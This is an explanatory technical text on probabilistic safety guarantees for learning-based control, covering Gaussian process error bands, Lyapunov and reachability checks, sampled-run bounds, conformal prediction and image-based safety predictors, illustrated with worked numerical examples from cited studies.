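A verifier can prove a neural certificate valid only if it has the system's equations and a bound on their error. When part of the equations is unknown, an engineer can estimate it from data with a Gaussian process, which also gives a standard deviation for the estimate at every state. The error bound can then be narrow where the system has operated and wide elsewhere, and the safe region can grow with more data.

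### From measurements to a mean and a standard deviation

Take the drone from Fisac and colleagues' experiment again, and suppose that the missing acceleration d depends only on the altitude x. The engineer starts by choosing a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the values of d at two altitudes should be related. A common choice is

- k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

with altitudes in metres. The kernel equals 1 for two identical altitudes, 0.61 for altitudes one metre apart and 0.01 for altitudes three metres apart. Before the first flight, the prediction is d = 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s².

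After n measurements, the prediction at any altitude x has this mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x):

- μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
- s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measured values and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between pairs of measured altitudes, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured altitude, and I is the identity matrix.

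Suppose the drone has made one measurement, 0.5 m/s² at an altitude of 1 metre, with a noise level of 0.1. At that altitude, the mean is now 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At 1.5 metres they are 0.44 and 0.48, and at 2.5 metres they are 0.16 and 0.95, close to their values before the flight.

The standard deviation depends on where the drone has flown but not on the values y it measured there, which appear only in the formula for the mean. Surprising measurements therefore do not increase the standard deviation unless the engineer adjusts the kernel.

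### A band that holds at every state at once

An interval of 1.96 standard deviations is 95 per cent reliable only at one altitude at a time, and a single wrong interval on the boundary of the safe region could let the drone escape. The multiplier therefore has to become a larger number β, chosen so that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- |d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·s(x) for all x at once

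Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger proved a bound of this kind in 2010. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, build their method on it. The multiplier is

- β² = 2B² + 300·γ·ln³(n/δ)

The bound assumes that the kernel can represent the unknown function as a weighted sum of kernel curves, or as a limit of such sums. It also assumes that the noise averages zero and never exceeds a known limit, and that B is an upper bound on the function's norm. The norm measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies relative to the kernel. With the kernel above, a function that changes from −1 to +1 over one metre has a norm of at least 2.3, and one that makes the same change over ten centimetres has a norm of at least 20.

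The remaining quantity, γ, is the largest amount of information that n measurements can give about the function. For many common kernels, γ grows more slowly than n, so the band can shrink with more data even though β increases.

In practice, this formula gives very wide bands. With 100 measurements, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, β is above 360. In their simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 and treated the model error as a random draw from the Gaussian process, instead of a fixed function with a bounded norm. Obtaining a tight value for the bound B is also "notoriously difficult in practice", according to Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*.

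### Checking a Lyapunov function across the band

In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, the engineer supplies an approximate model f, a fixed policy and a Lyapunov function V. The true system changes at the rate f(x) + g(x), where g is the unknown part. For one state variable, V therefore changes at the rate

- V′(x)·(f(x) + g(x))

The slope V′ and the model f are known, so if g(x) is normally distributed, this rate is too, with mean V′(x)·(f(x) + μ(x)) and standard deviation |V′(x)|·s(x).

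The system is safe if V falls even in the worst case within the band. Suppose the predicted rate of change of V at some state is −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and β is 3. The worst case is −0.10 + 3 × 0.02 = −0.04, so V still falls and the state passes. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the worst case is +0.02 and the state fails, even though the predicted rate is the same.

A computer can check only finitely many states, so it checks a grid of them. Between grid points, the rate could be higher than at the points, but by no more than a constant L times the grid spacing τ. The worst case at each grid point must therefore lie below −Lτ instead of just below zero. If L is 2, the state whose worst case is −0.04 passes on a grid with spacing 0.01, where the threshold is −0.02, but fails with spacing 0.03, where the threshold is −0.06.

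The program then searches for the largest c such that every grid point with V ≤ c passes. The engineer must also provide a small starting region already known to be safe. It covers the states next to the resting state, where the rate approaches zero and the test cannot succeed.

### Growing the region by experiment

To enlarge the region, the controller drives the system to the state inside it with the largest standard deviation, takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process. This narrows the band, so more grid points pass the test and c can increase. As long as the band contains the true function, every experiment stays inside the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that a variant of this procedure finds, to a chosen accuracy and in finitely many experiments, the largest region that the same test could certify if g were known exactly.

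The test system was a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover from angles above 30 degrees. The approximate model was linear, ignored friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. The region computed from this model alone included unsafe states. The learning procedure started from angles of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its region was larger than the starting set and lay inside the true safe region. It was smaller than the true region partly because of the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce. This is a single simulated example, and because β was 2, the proved probability does not apply to it.

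The 2016 method keeps the policy fixed and assumes that some controller can reach each chosen state safely. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) shows how to improve the policy as well, using stability certificates from a statistical model. The paper also gives safety and exploration guarantees for an algorithm that drives the system to the states and inputs it needs to try. It describes these results as a first step towards methods for real-world problems.

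### One probability for the whole map

The check produces a map that labels each state safe or unsafe, as a deterministic estimate does. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every state marked safe is safe. This does not mean that each state has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, or that 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the band misses the true function somewhere, the map may contain many errors or none.

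States pass by different margins. Suppose two states both have a predicted rate of −0.10, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. The first rate is five standard deviations below zero and the second is ten. Both states get the same label, and the bound does not give a separate probability for each.

As in Fisac and colleagues' method, the probability only sets the width of the band, and the rest is a deterministic worst-case calculation.

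### Replacing the grid with polynomials

Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, avoid the grid by choosing a polynomial kernel. The mean is then a polynomial of the same degree as the kernel, and the variance is a polynomial of twice that degree. Sum-of-squares programming can therefore check the Lyapunov condition at all states in a region, for every model error e within the band, defined for each state variable by e² ≤ β²·s(x)².

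The same program can also search for a new policy and a new Lyapunov function after each round of data, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues keep both fixed. This search is not convex, so the program alternates between the unknowns. It also treats the errors as variables, which doubles the number of variables. For a system with six state variables and a condition of degree 6, the matrix the solver must find grows from 84 rows to 455. The known part of the dynamics must be polynomial, and a polynomial must approximate the unknown part closely.

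### Checking only the current state

A controller can also apply the Lyapunov test only at the system's current state. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour et al., 2026) combines a known linear model with a Gaussian process for the nonlinear remainder. At each step, a quadratic program finds the input that stays closest to a linear controller's input while making V fall fast enough, even in the worst case within the band.

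In a simulated system with two state variables, the certified region grew by 27.7 per cent over twelve rounds without a violation. In a simulation of three connected water tanks, the controller kept all levels between 45 and 87 per cent for about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety test, one level briefly fell to 44.8 per cent.

The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The program may relax the Lyapunov condition, at a penalty, when no input satisfies it, and the proof does not cover such steps. Even when V falls, the next state is certain to pass the test only if all states with a lower V also pass, and checking the current state does not establish this. The proof also adds up the risks of the individual steps, so at 100 steps per second and a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, the sum reaches 100 per cent after ten seconds. In the first three rounds of the two-variable test, the 95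 per cent intervals contained only 37 per cent of the test points, so the absence of violations does not confirm the stated probability.

### Gaussian processes in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can use the same band without a Lyapunov function. The model affects that calculation only through the Hamiltonian, the fastest rate at which any input can raise the safety margin V at a given state x. For a slope p of V and dynamics f(x,u), it is the largest value of p·f(x,u) over all inputs u.

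Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, learn f entirely from data, with no approximate model to start from. They replace the Hamiltonian with a cautious version:

- the largest value over u of p·μ(x,u) − β·(standard deviation of p·f(x,u))

If the true dynamics lie within the band, this value is never too high, apart from numerical error. The computed V is therefore never too high either, so the resulting safe region lies inside the true one.

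Oh and colleagues choose β in two ways. Both assume that the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process, so they need no bound on a norm. For the sampling method, they draw 1,000 random functions that fit the data and record each function's greatest distance from the mean on the grid, in standard deviations. To allow a 10 per cent chance of error, they set β to about the 90th percentile of these distances. The analytic method adds a safety term to the average of the greatest distances and also covers the states between grid points.

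The first test system had two state variables and one input, and its dynamics were drawn from a Gaussian process. One state variable had to stay between −1 and 1 for one second. The table lists the share of the true safe region recovered with each value of β from 100 noise-free measurements.

| Allowed chance of error | Analytic β | Region recovered | Sampled β | Region recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
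| 50% | 5.48 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 78.8% |
| 10% | 6.45 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 74.6% |
| 1% | 7.33 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 70.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.02 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 68.3% |

For comparison, a method that uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole system recovered 51.3 per cent, even though Oh and colleagues gave it a constant computed from the true dynamics. The analytic β makes the band far wider than necessary. With an allowed error of 50 per cent, the band still contained 99.7 per cent of randomly drawn functions.

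The second system had polynomial dynamics and had to reach a small disc without leaving a square. From 50 measurements, the Gaussian process recovered 92.4 per cent of the true region with one kernel and 57.0 per cent with a kernel that assumes rougher functions. The Lipschitz method recovered 11.4 per cent. Oh and colleagues calibrated the sampled β on only 10,000 of the grid's 100 million combinations of state and input. Their theorem requires calibration on all of them, so it does not cover this result.

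### Predicting several steps ahead

Predictive controllers need predictions many steps ahead, but a learned Gaussian process predicts only one step at a time. Each later prediction starts from an uncertain state, and passing a normal distribution through a nonlinear function generally produces a distribution with no simple formula.

Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual approximations, in which a controller linearises the model around the predicted mean, calculates only the mean and variance of the next state, or follows a few representative points. Each gives an approximate mean and covariance for every step of the plan. The controller then turns the chance constraint into an ordinary one by adding a margin. For a speed limit, the predicted speed plus β standard deviations must stay below the limit.

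In an example from Schoellig and colleagues, a simulated car crosses unknown terrain with a speed limit of 0.6. Without a margin, it breaks the limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduces the violations but raises the value of the objective that the controller tries to minimise. When they added measurements from a part of the terrain that the original data did not cover, the car stayed within the limit with the same margin and a lower objective value.

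The approximations can invalidate the stated probability, especially if they treat the errors at different steps as independent. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds a new error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the new errors are independent, the standard deviation after ten steps is 0.26. But a force missing from the model is often similar at neighbouring states, so the model may be wrong in the same direction at every step. If the new error is identical each time, the standard deviation is 0.80. A margin of two standard deviations calculated by assuming independence would be 0.52, too small to cover even a one-standard-deviation error in the model.

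In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) keep the guarantee by constructing confidence regions that provably contain whole predicted trajectories. Each plan must also end in a terminal set, as in the linear case. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole.

One way to build such regions is to enclose all possible states in an ellipsoid, then compute another ellipsoid that contains every possible next state. Each ellipsoid is generally larger than the set it encloses, and this excess accumulates from step to step, as it does in conservative linearisation. Schoellig and colleagues report that these confidence regions are often hard to obtain or too conservative in practice, and name sampling-based margins as one solution.

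### Drawing whole functions

A program can preserve the connection between steps by drawing a complete function from the Gaussian process and following it over the whole plan. If this function underestimates the wind at one state, it does so every time the path returns there. Drawing many functions gives a set of possible paths. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues developed this idea in their 2025 work on finite-sample reachability, which concerns how many functions are enough for a guarantee. Tokmak and colleagues group this approach with the worst-case methods that depend on a bound on the function's norm.

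Tokmak and colleagues' own method replaces that bound with the assumption that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random functions they sample. They draw functions that fit the data and use the highest and lowest values at each point as the edges of the band. These functions need not come from a Gaussian process and may contain jumps.

In one example with 1,000 points, the goal was a band that contained the true function with 90 per cent probability, and 99.9 per cent confidence that the samples had produced such a band. The standard theory required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of these touched the edges of the band. A refined calculation that uses this number required 1,877 functions in total, and the final band used only 674 of them.

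The method was applied to a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. The unknown functions described how two controller settings affected performance and the largest angles during a run, so the safe set consisted of controller settings, not states. In 20 runs, the algorithm found a pair of settings that made the oscillations much smaller, and no run exceeded the angle limits. The guarantee applies to each run separately and allows a 10 per cent chance of a violation. If the runs were independent, it would ensure only a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20 safely, so the guarantee alone does not explain the result.

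### What the calculation costs

Exact Gaussian process regression requires computation proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. A controller that records 100 measurements per second has 1,000 after 10 seconds and 10,000 after 100 seconds. The larger data set requires 1,000 times as much computation, and its matrix K fills 800 megabytes.

Sparse approximations summarise the data with a few representative points. In Tonini and colleagues' tank simulation, an exact model with 200 measurements took 66.5 seconds, while a sparse one with 30 representative points took 0.026 seconds. The matrix calculation for 200 measurements normally takes much less than a second, so the 66.5 seconds probably includes fitting the kernel. The sparse model's prediction error was about 10 per cent larger. For one of the tanks, the share of test points inside the 95 per cent intervals fell from 100 to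 83 per cent, so a safety check based on those intervals would be less reliable.

The grid adds further computation, which grows with the number of state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a spacing of 0.002 for the pendulum. If every variable ranges over one unit, this gives 250,000 points for two variables and more than 10³² for twelve, and the program has to evaluate the mean and standard deviation at each one. Oh and colleagues' sampling method also needs the covariance between every pair of grid points. For their first test system, with 15,129 combinations of state and input, the covariance matrix takes about 1.8 gigabytes.

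Gaussian processes can therefore represent nonlinear dynamics, but high-dimensional systems remain an obstacle. The test systems, including the pendulums, cart, car and tanks, had two to four state variables.

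## Safety probabilities from sampled runs

A Gaussian process attaches a probability to a safe region, but a program still has to check that region on a grid or with a polynomial certificate, and every extra state variable makes the check harder. Sampling can reduce this computation. An engineer simulates the system from randomly drawn starting states and counts the runs that end in a safety violation. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables.

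### The exact probability also needs a grid

Suppose the model is exact and the disturbance has a known distribution. A program can then compute, for every state, the highest probability with which any policy keeps the system inside its constraints for a given number of steps. Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Stochastic reachability of a target tube*, describe the standard method, dynamic programming, which works backwards in time like the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation. At the last step, the probability is 1 inside the constraints and 0 outside. For each earlier step k and each state x inside the constraints, the rule is

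- Vₖ(x) = the largest value, over all inputs u, of the average of Vₖ₊₁ at the next state

In the scalar system x' = 1.2x + u + w, x is again limited to between −1 and 1 and u to between −0.25 and 0.25, but w now follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. From x = 0.9, the best input leads to 0.83 + w. With one step to go, the system stays safe if w is at most 0.17, which has a probability of 95.5 per cent. With two steps to go, the program averages the one-step probabilities over all states that can follow 0.9 and gets 92.5 per cent.

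The memory needed for dynamic programming grows as fast as in the worst-case calculation, and each update also averages over many possible next states. Vinod and Oishi's program took about six seconds for a system with two state variables, but they call a spacecraft docking problem with four variables intractable by this method. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) notes that nonlinear systems with random disturbances typically have no formula for the safety probability, so researchers use dynamic programming despite its computational complexity.

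Vinod and Oishi use convex optimisation instead of a grid. Starting from one safe state, their algorithm searches in several directions for the furthest state that still meets a chosen safety probability. Every state in the convex hull of these end points also meets that probability. On a laptop, this took 12 to 15 minutes for a system with 40 state variables and a horizon of five steps. They used only eight directions, so the result is a thin slice of the 40-dimensional safe region. The method requires linear dynamics, because otherwise the safe region may not be convex. Linear dynamics therefore help with probabilities for the same reason they help with deterministic labels.

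Liu and colleagues instead compute the reachable set without noise, using any deterministic method, and then enlarge it by a radius that covers the effect of the noise with high probability. This can make the estimate much less conservative. Suppose a state changes only through random gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the engineer wants a margin that covers their total effect after 100 steps with 99.9 per cent probability. Bounding each gust separately and adding the bounds gives a margin of 44, while using the distribution of the sum gives 3.3. Computing the noise-free set still involves all the difficulties of deterministic reachability analysis.

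### Counting safe runs

A sampled run starts from a randomly drawn state, applies a fixed policy and random disturbances, and lasts for a fixed time. Let p be the unknown share of such runs that end in a violation. The chance that N independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is ε or more, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. An engineer who wants to claim that p is below ε, and accepts a chance β of being misled by a lucky sample, therefore needs enough runs to make (1 − ε)ᴺ no larger than β. Taking logarithms gives

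- N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

It takes 688 runs without a failure to show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This number is the same for linear and nonlinear dynamics, and for a state with two variables or two hundred, although a larger model takes longer to simulate.

Increasing the confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number of runs only from 688 to 3,666, but reducing ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs. In its guidance for large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects a catastrophic failure to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. To show this from flight records with 99.9 per cent confidence, an operator would need about 6.9 billion flight hours without such a failure, or nearly 790,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A simulator that completes each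 flight hour in a millisecond could run that many hours in 80 days, but the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft.

The failure rate is also an average over the starting states. Suppose the drone crashes from every state in one small corner of its range, and one in a thousand starting states lies in that corner. The chance that none of the 688 runs starts there is then 50 per cent. Adding state variables can make a dangerous region easier to miss. If the region covers half the range of each variable, it contains a quarter of all states with two variables but only one in 4,096 with twelve. With twelve variables, 688 evenly drawn starting states would miss it entirely 85 per cent of the time. The claim that fewer than 1 per cent of runs fail would be correct, but the learner could still fly into the dangerous region.

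### Scenario optimisation

The basic count applies to a policy or region that the engineer fixed beforehand, whereas scenario optimisation uses the samples to choose the design. The engineer draws N disturbances and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint for all N, rather than for every possible disturbance. The engineer then bounds the probability that this design will violate the constraint under a new disturbance.

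Suppose an engineer measures 688 independent gusts and takes the largest as the disturbance bound. Let q be the gust strength that only 1 per cent of gusts exceed. More than 1 per cent of gusts can exceed the chosen bound only if all 688 measured gusts were weaker than q, which has probability 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1 per cent. Choosing one number from the samples therefore requires no more samples than testing a fixed design.

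A design with several numbers can fit the samples more closely, so the engineer needs more samples. For a convex problem with ten design variables, the same guarantee takes about 2,300 samples. This result does not apply to training a neural network, which is not a convex problem. The engineer can instead train the network first and then test it on new samples.

The engineer can also discard samples that would make the design too conservative, or accept some failures in the test. With k discarded samples or observed failures, the condition for one design variable becomes

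- the sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is ε. For ε = 1 per cent and β = 0.1 per cent, the required number of runs is 688 with no failures, 920 with one, and about 2,400 with ten.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an error margin around the output of any predictor. Suppose a neural network predicts a drone's smallest distance from its constraints during a flight. An engineer records 99 new flights and calculates how far the prediction exceeded the true distance in each. The 95th smallest of these errors is, say, 0.3 metres.

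If the next flight comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it is at most 0.3 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The engineer subtracts 0.3 metres from the predicted distance to get a distance that the drone will keep with that probability. The argument requires no assumption about the dynamics or the quality of the network, although a poor network leads to a wider margin.

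The 95 per cent figure is an average over all flights and over all sets of 99 recorded flights that the engineer might have collected. For about one set in ten, the margin would cover fewer than 92 per cent of future flights. The errors can also be concentrated among the flights that a safety filter accepts. If the filter accepts only the tenth of flights with the highest predicted distances, and the margin is wrong for 5 per cent of all flights, those errors could all fall within that tenth, making the margin wrong for half of the accepted flights.

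*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) proves that the usual form of conformal prediction, which calibrates the predictor on data separate from its training data, is a special case of scenario optimisation. For a fixed safe region with k failures in N tests, both methods give the inequality above.

### Checking a neural Hamilton–Jacobi solution

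Lin and Bansal use this inequality to check DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021. DeepReach replaces the grid in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs the safety margin V. The training program measures how far the network's slopes are from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states and times, then changes the weights to reduce that error, so it needs no example solutions. The required memory depends on how complicated V is rather than on a grid resolution.

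The network approximates V, so some states with a positive output may be unsafe. To test a region, Lin and Bansal draw random states from it, simulate each one under the network's policy, and count the violations. Their earlier method could certify only regions in which the test found no violation, so a few violations could force it to discard a large part of the region.

In the main example, three cars drive at constant speed and steer to avoid each other. Each car has two position variables and a heading, so the system has nine state variables, too many for a grid. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula requires 3,684,118 runs without a violation to certify a failure rate below 0.001 per cent. Allowing some violations lowered the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent but enlarged the certified region by about 45 per cent.

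Lin and Bansal also retrain the network on simulated outcomes and give much more weight to errors that make a state look safer than it is. They then look for the largest region in which at most 0.01 per cent of states are unsafe:

| System | State variables | Certified volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
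| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original network gave no region that met the requirement. The test detected this but could not correct it, so the size of the certified region still depends on how well training worked.

Trying many regions on the same samples and reporting the best one could make the stated confidence too high. With β = 10⁻¹⁶ this hardly matters, because even after trying a million regions, the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

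These results show how far sampling can extend the method for nonlinear systems, but they cover only simulated runs of limited length without disturbances. Random sampling would rarely produce the worst possible sequence of gusts, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Predicting safety from camera images

DeepReach needs the state as its input, but some controllers steer directly from camera images. If a controller cannot measure the state, an exact calculation must use probability distributions over states. According to *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis of Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014), the dimension problem is then even greater than when the state is known.

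Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, instead train neural networks to predict safety from recent images, without a model of the vehicle or the camera. They test the approach in simulation on a racing car, which is safe while it is on the track, and a pole on a cart, which is safe while the pole leans no more than 6 degrees. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, add a test on a Donkey Car, a small real car that steers by camera and has to stay in the right-hand lane.

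The networks predict whether the system will be safe a given number of steps ahead, not whether it will stay safe until then. Some, which Mao and colleagues call monolithic, predict directly from the images. Others, which they call composite, first compress the images into a short list of numbers, forecast how those numbers will change, and then judge whether the forecast is safe. In 2024, they were surprised to find that monolithic predictors did better at long range. In 2025, with newer networks, they reported the opposite, but the best composite predictor was clearly ahead at the longest range only for the racing car. For the cart pole and the Donkey Car, the best predictors of both types had identical scores.

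Mao and colleagues first use separate data to turn a network's output into a probability, for example by isotonic regression, which replaces the outputs with observed safety frequencies while preserving their order. They then sort the predictions into bins with equal numbers of samples. In each bin, they repeatedly draw random samples, compare the average predicted probability with the share that was safe, and use conformal prediction to bound the difference. A prediction of 0.80 in a bin with a bound of 0.05 gives an interval from 0.75 to 0.85.

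The table lists the 2025 results for a monolithic network. The F1 score combines the share of situations labelled safe that were safe with the share of safe situations that were labelled safe. The calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed probabilities across the bins.

| System | Steps ahead | F1 score | Unsafe situations labelled safe | Calibration error before adjustment | After |
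|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88% | 27% | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Racing car | 180 | 74% | 54% | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.7% | 8% | 0.135 | 0.003 |
| Cart pole | 30 | 95% | 34% | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 89% | 26% | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 77% | 43% | 0.280 | 0.075 |

As the network predicted further ahead, its labels became much less reliable, but the adjusted probabilities for the two simulated systems stayed well calibrated. Mao and colleagues conclude that for highly uncertain systems of this kind, predicting a probability is more suitable than predicting a label.

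But a calibrated probability can contain very little information. If 70 per cent of situations turn out safe, a predictor that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but gives the controller no information about the current situation. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), penalises this. One composite network had a calibration error of only 0.0007 for the racing car at 180 steps, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 scored by always predicting 0.5. The controller therefore needs predictions that are both calibrated and specific to the current situation, and specific predictions become harder at long range for probabilities as well as for labels.

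In the 2025 tests, the conformal bounds were meant to cover 95 per cent of cases and contained the calibration error in 96 to 99 per cent. The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the Donkey Car. The 2024 bounds were much smaller, at 0.022 for the racing car and 0.0041 for the cart pole, possibly in part because the formula was different. With 1,000 sorted errors, the 2024 formula selects the 476th, close to the median, while the 2025 formula selects the 951st, as 95 per cent coverage requires.

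Even with the later formula, the bound applies to the average of a bin, not to a single image, and the repeated draws all come from the same recorded data. The bound also depends on the samples being independent, and Mao and colleagues state that each one comes from a separate run. Neighbouring images from a single run would be almost identical, so thousands of them could contain little more information than one.

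Training also requires many examples of failure, which are hard to collect on a real machine. For the Donkey Car, people spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 images.

### When the policy or the surroundings change

All these guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A learner breaks this assumption whenever it changes its policy. If the old policy drove slowly and the new one drives fast, 688 safe runs with the old policy do not bound the new one's failure rate.

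A backup controller does not fully solve this problem. Suppose a safety filter uses a DeepReach region in which at most 0.01 per cent of states are unsafe. The learner does not visit states at random, and the filter hands control to the backup at the region's boundary, where a small error in V can cause an unsafe state to be labelled safe. Far more than 0.01 per cent of handovers could therefore fail.

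The engineer can repeat the test after every policy update. To keep the total chance of a misleading test at 0.1 per cent over 1,000 updates, each test needs a β of one in a million. This takes 1,375 runs per update instead of 688, which is often practical in a simulator, but on a real machine the engineer would have to make these runs before knowing whether the new policy is safe.

Changes in the surroundings or the images require other methods. While the system is running, Mao and colleagues (2025) adapt the network that judges forecast images. They make several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and average the network's predictions. They then change the network's weights slightly to move the average closer to a clear answer. This requires no safety labels. On strongly distorted forecast images of the racing car, the method reduced the share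 of unsafe situations labelled safe from 53 to 7 per cent. The share fell less for the Donkey Car, from 18 to 9 per cent, and for the cart pole, from 22 to 17 per cent.

This adaptation corrects for distorted images, but not for driving situations missing from the training data. For those, Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal intervals, which they expect to widen. However, each bin's interval width comes from old data. An unfamiliar situation can move a prediction into another bin, but that bin's interval is not guaranteed to be wide enough.

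Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin during operation. After each prediction, the program updates the error rate α that it uses to set the next margin:

- new α = old α + γ · (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α from 0.05 to 0.0405, which widens the next margin, while a success raises it to 0.0505. The long-run share of misses approaches the target even if the distribution keeps changing. However, the rule gives no guarantee for any single prediction, and it widens the margin only after a miss, when the system may already have crashed.

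*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with the changing policy by sampling possible models of the system instead of runs. The method draws each model as a complete function from a Gaussian process and accepts a new policy only if it meets a tightened safety constraint in every sampled model. If one of these models is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe on the real system, and the learner can keep changing its policy without new test runs. The constraint limits the average cost of an episode, so individual runs may still exceed the limit. The method also needs at least one policy that is safe under all the models considered possible at the start.

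The same formula gives the number of models needed, with ε replaced by the chance that a random model is close enough to the real system. The model has to be close for every state variable, so this chance shrinks exponentially as variables are added. If the chance is 10 per cent for each variable, 99.9 per cent confidence requires 66 models for one variable, 688 for two, 6,905 for three and almost 7 trillion for twelve. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models gave safe policies in practice, including on real hardware, although the proof does not apply with so few models.

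## Safety probabilities on a reduced state space

A safety filter cannot use a failure rate averaged over all starting states to determine whether the drone's current state is safe. That requires simulated runs from similar states, which are rare when the state has many variables. With twelve variables, a grid with only two values per variable has 4,096 cells, so 10,000 runs average fewer than three per cell. Zhou, Oguz, Leibold and Buss, who made the claim about linear systems, avoid this problem by reducing the state to a few numbers, usually two, and estimating safety from those.

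In *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems* (2020), Zhou, Oguz and colleagues chose the numbers by hand. In the 2021 paper that contains the claim, a program learns them from simulations. In both papers, a state counts as safe if a fixed backup controller can bring the system back to rest from it. That controller takes over when the estimated probability of safety falls to a threshold, and the outcome of its attempt is added to the data.

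### Why the estimate has to be a probability

Suppose the two numbers are a quadcopter's forward and sideways speeds. An upright drone and an upside-down one can both have speeds of zero. The upright one is hovering, while the other may hit the ground before it can turn over. Even with an exact model and no wind, the pair (0, 0) therefore doesn't determine whether the drone is safe. A program can only estimate what share of the states with those speeds are safe.

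The program could in principle assign deterministic labels by calling a pair safe only when every state that maps to it is safe. But then the hovering drone would count as unsafe because it shares a pair with the upside-down one, and checking every state would bring back the original twelve-variable problem. The probability is needed because of the reduction, not because the dynamics are nonlinear, since a linear system reduced in this way could also have safe and unsafe states that map to the same pair.

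Zhou and colleagues give two more reasons, which apply when the initial estimate comes from a simpler model. One of their examples treats a two-link pendulum as a one-link pendulum, using only the position and speed of its centre of mass. The two-link pendulum may be unable to follow the one-link pendulum's recovery path, so a state that looks safe can be unsafe. Its second joint may also let it recover from states where the one-link pendulum would fall.

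### Two numbers chosen by hand

In the main test of the 2020 framework, a small quadcopter called the Crazyflie learned to fly at a constant speed. The reduced state consisted of its rates of rotation in roll and pitch. Zhou and colleagues would have preferred to include the roll and pitch angles, but left them out so that they could draw the results as a map. The program initially treated rates of up to 4 radians per second as safe and revised the map as outcomes came in.

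The table lists how often the backup controller recovered the drone in simulation.

| Safety estimate | Threshold | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None (backup only below 0.7 metres) | – | 25% |
| From recorded outcomes alone | 0.5 | 58% |
| From outcomes and the initial map | 0.2 | 53% |
| From outcomes and the initial map | 0.5 | 77% |
| From outcomes and the initial map | 0.8 | 91% |

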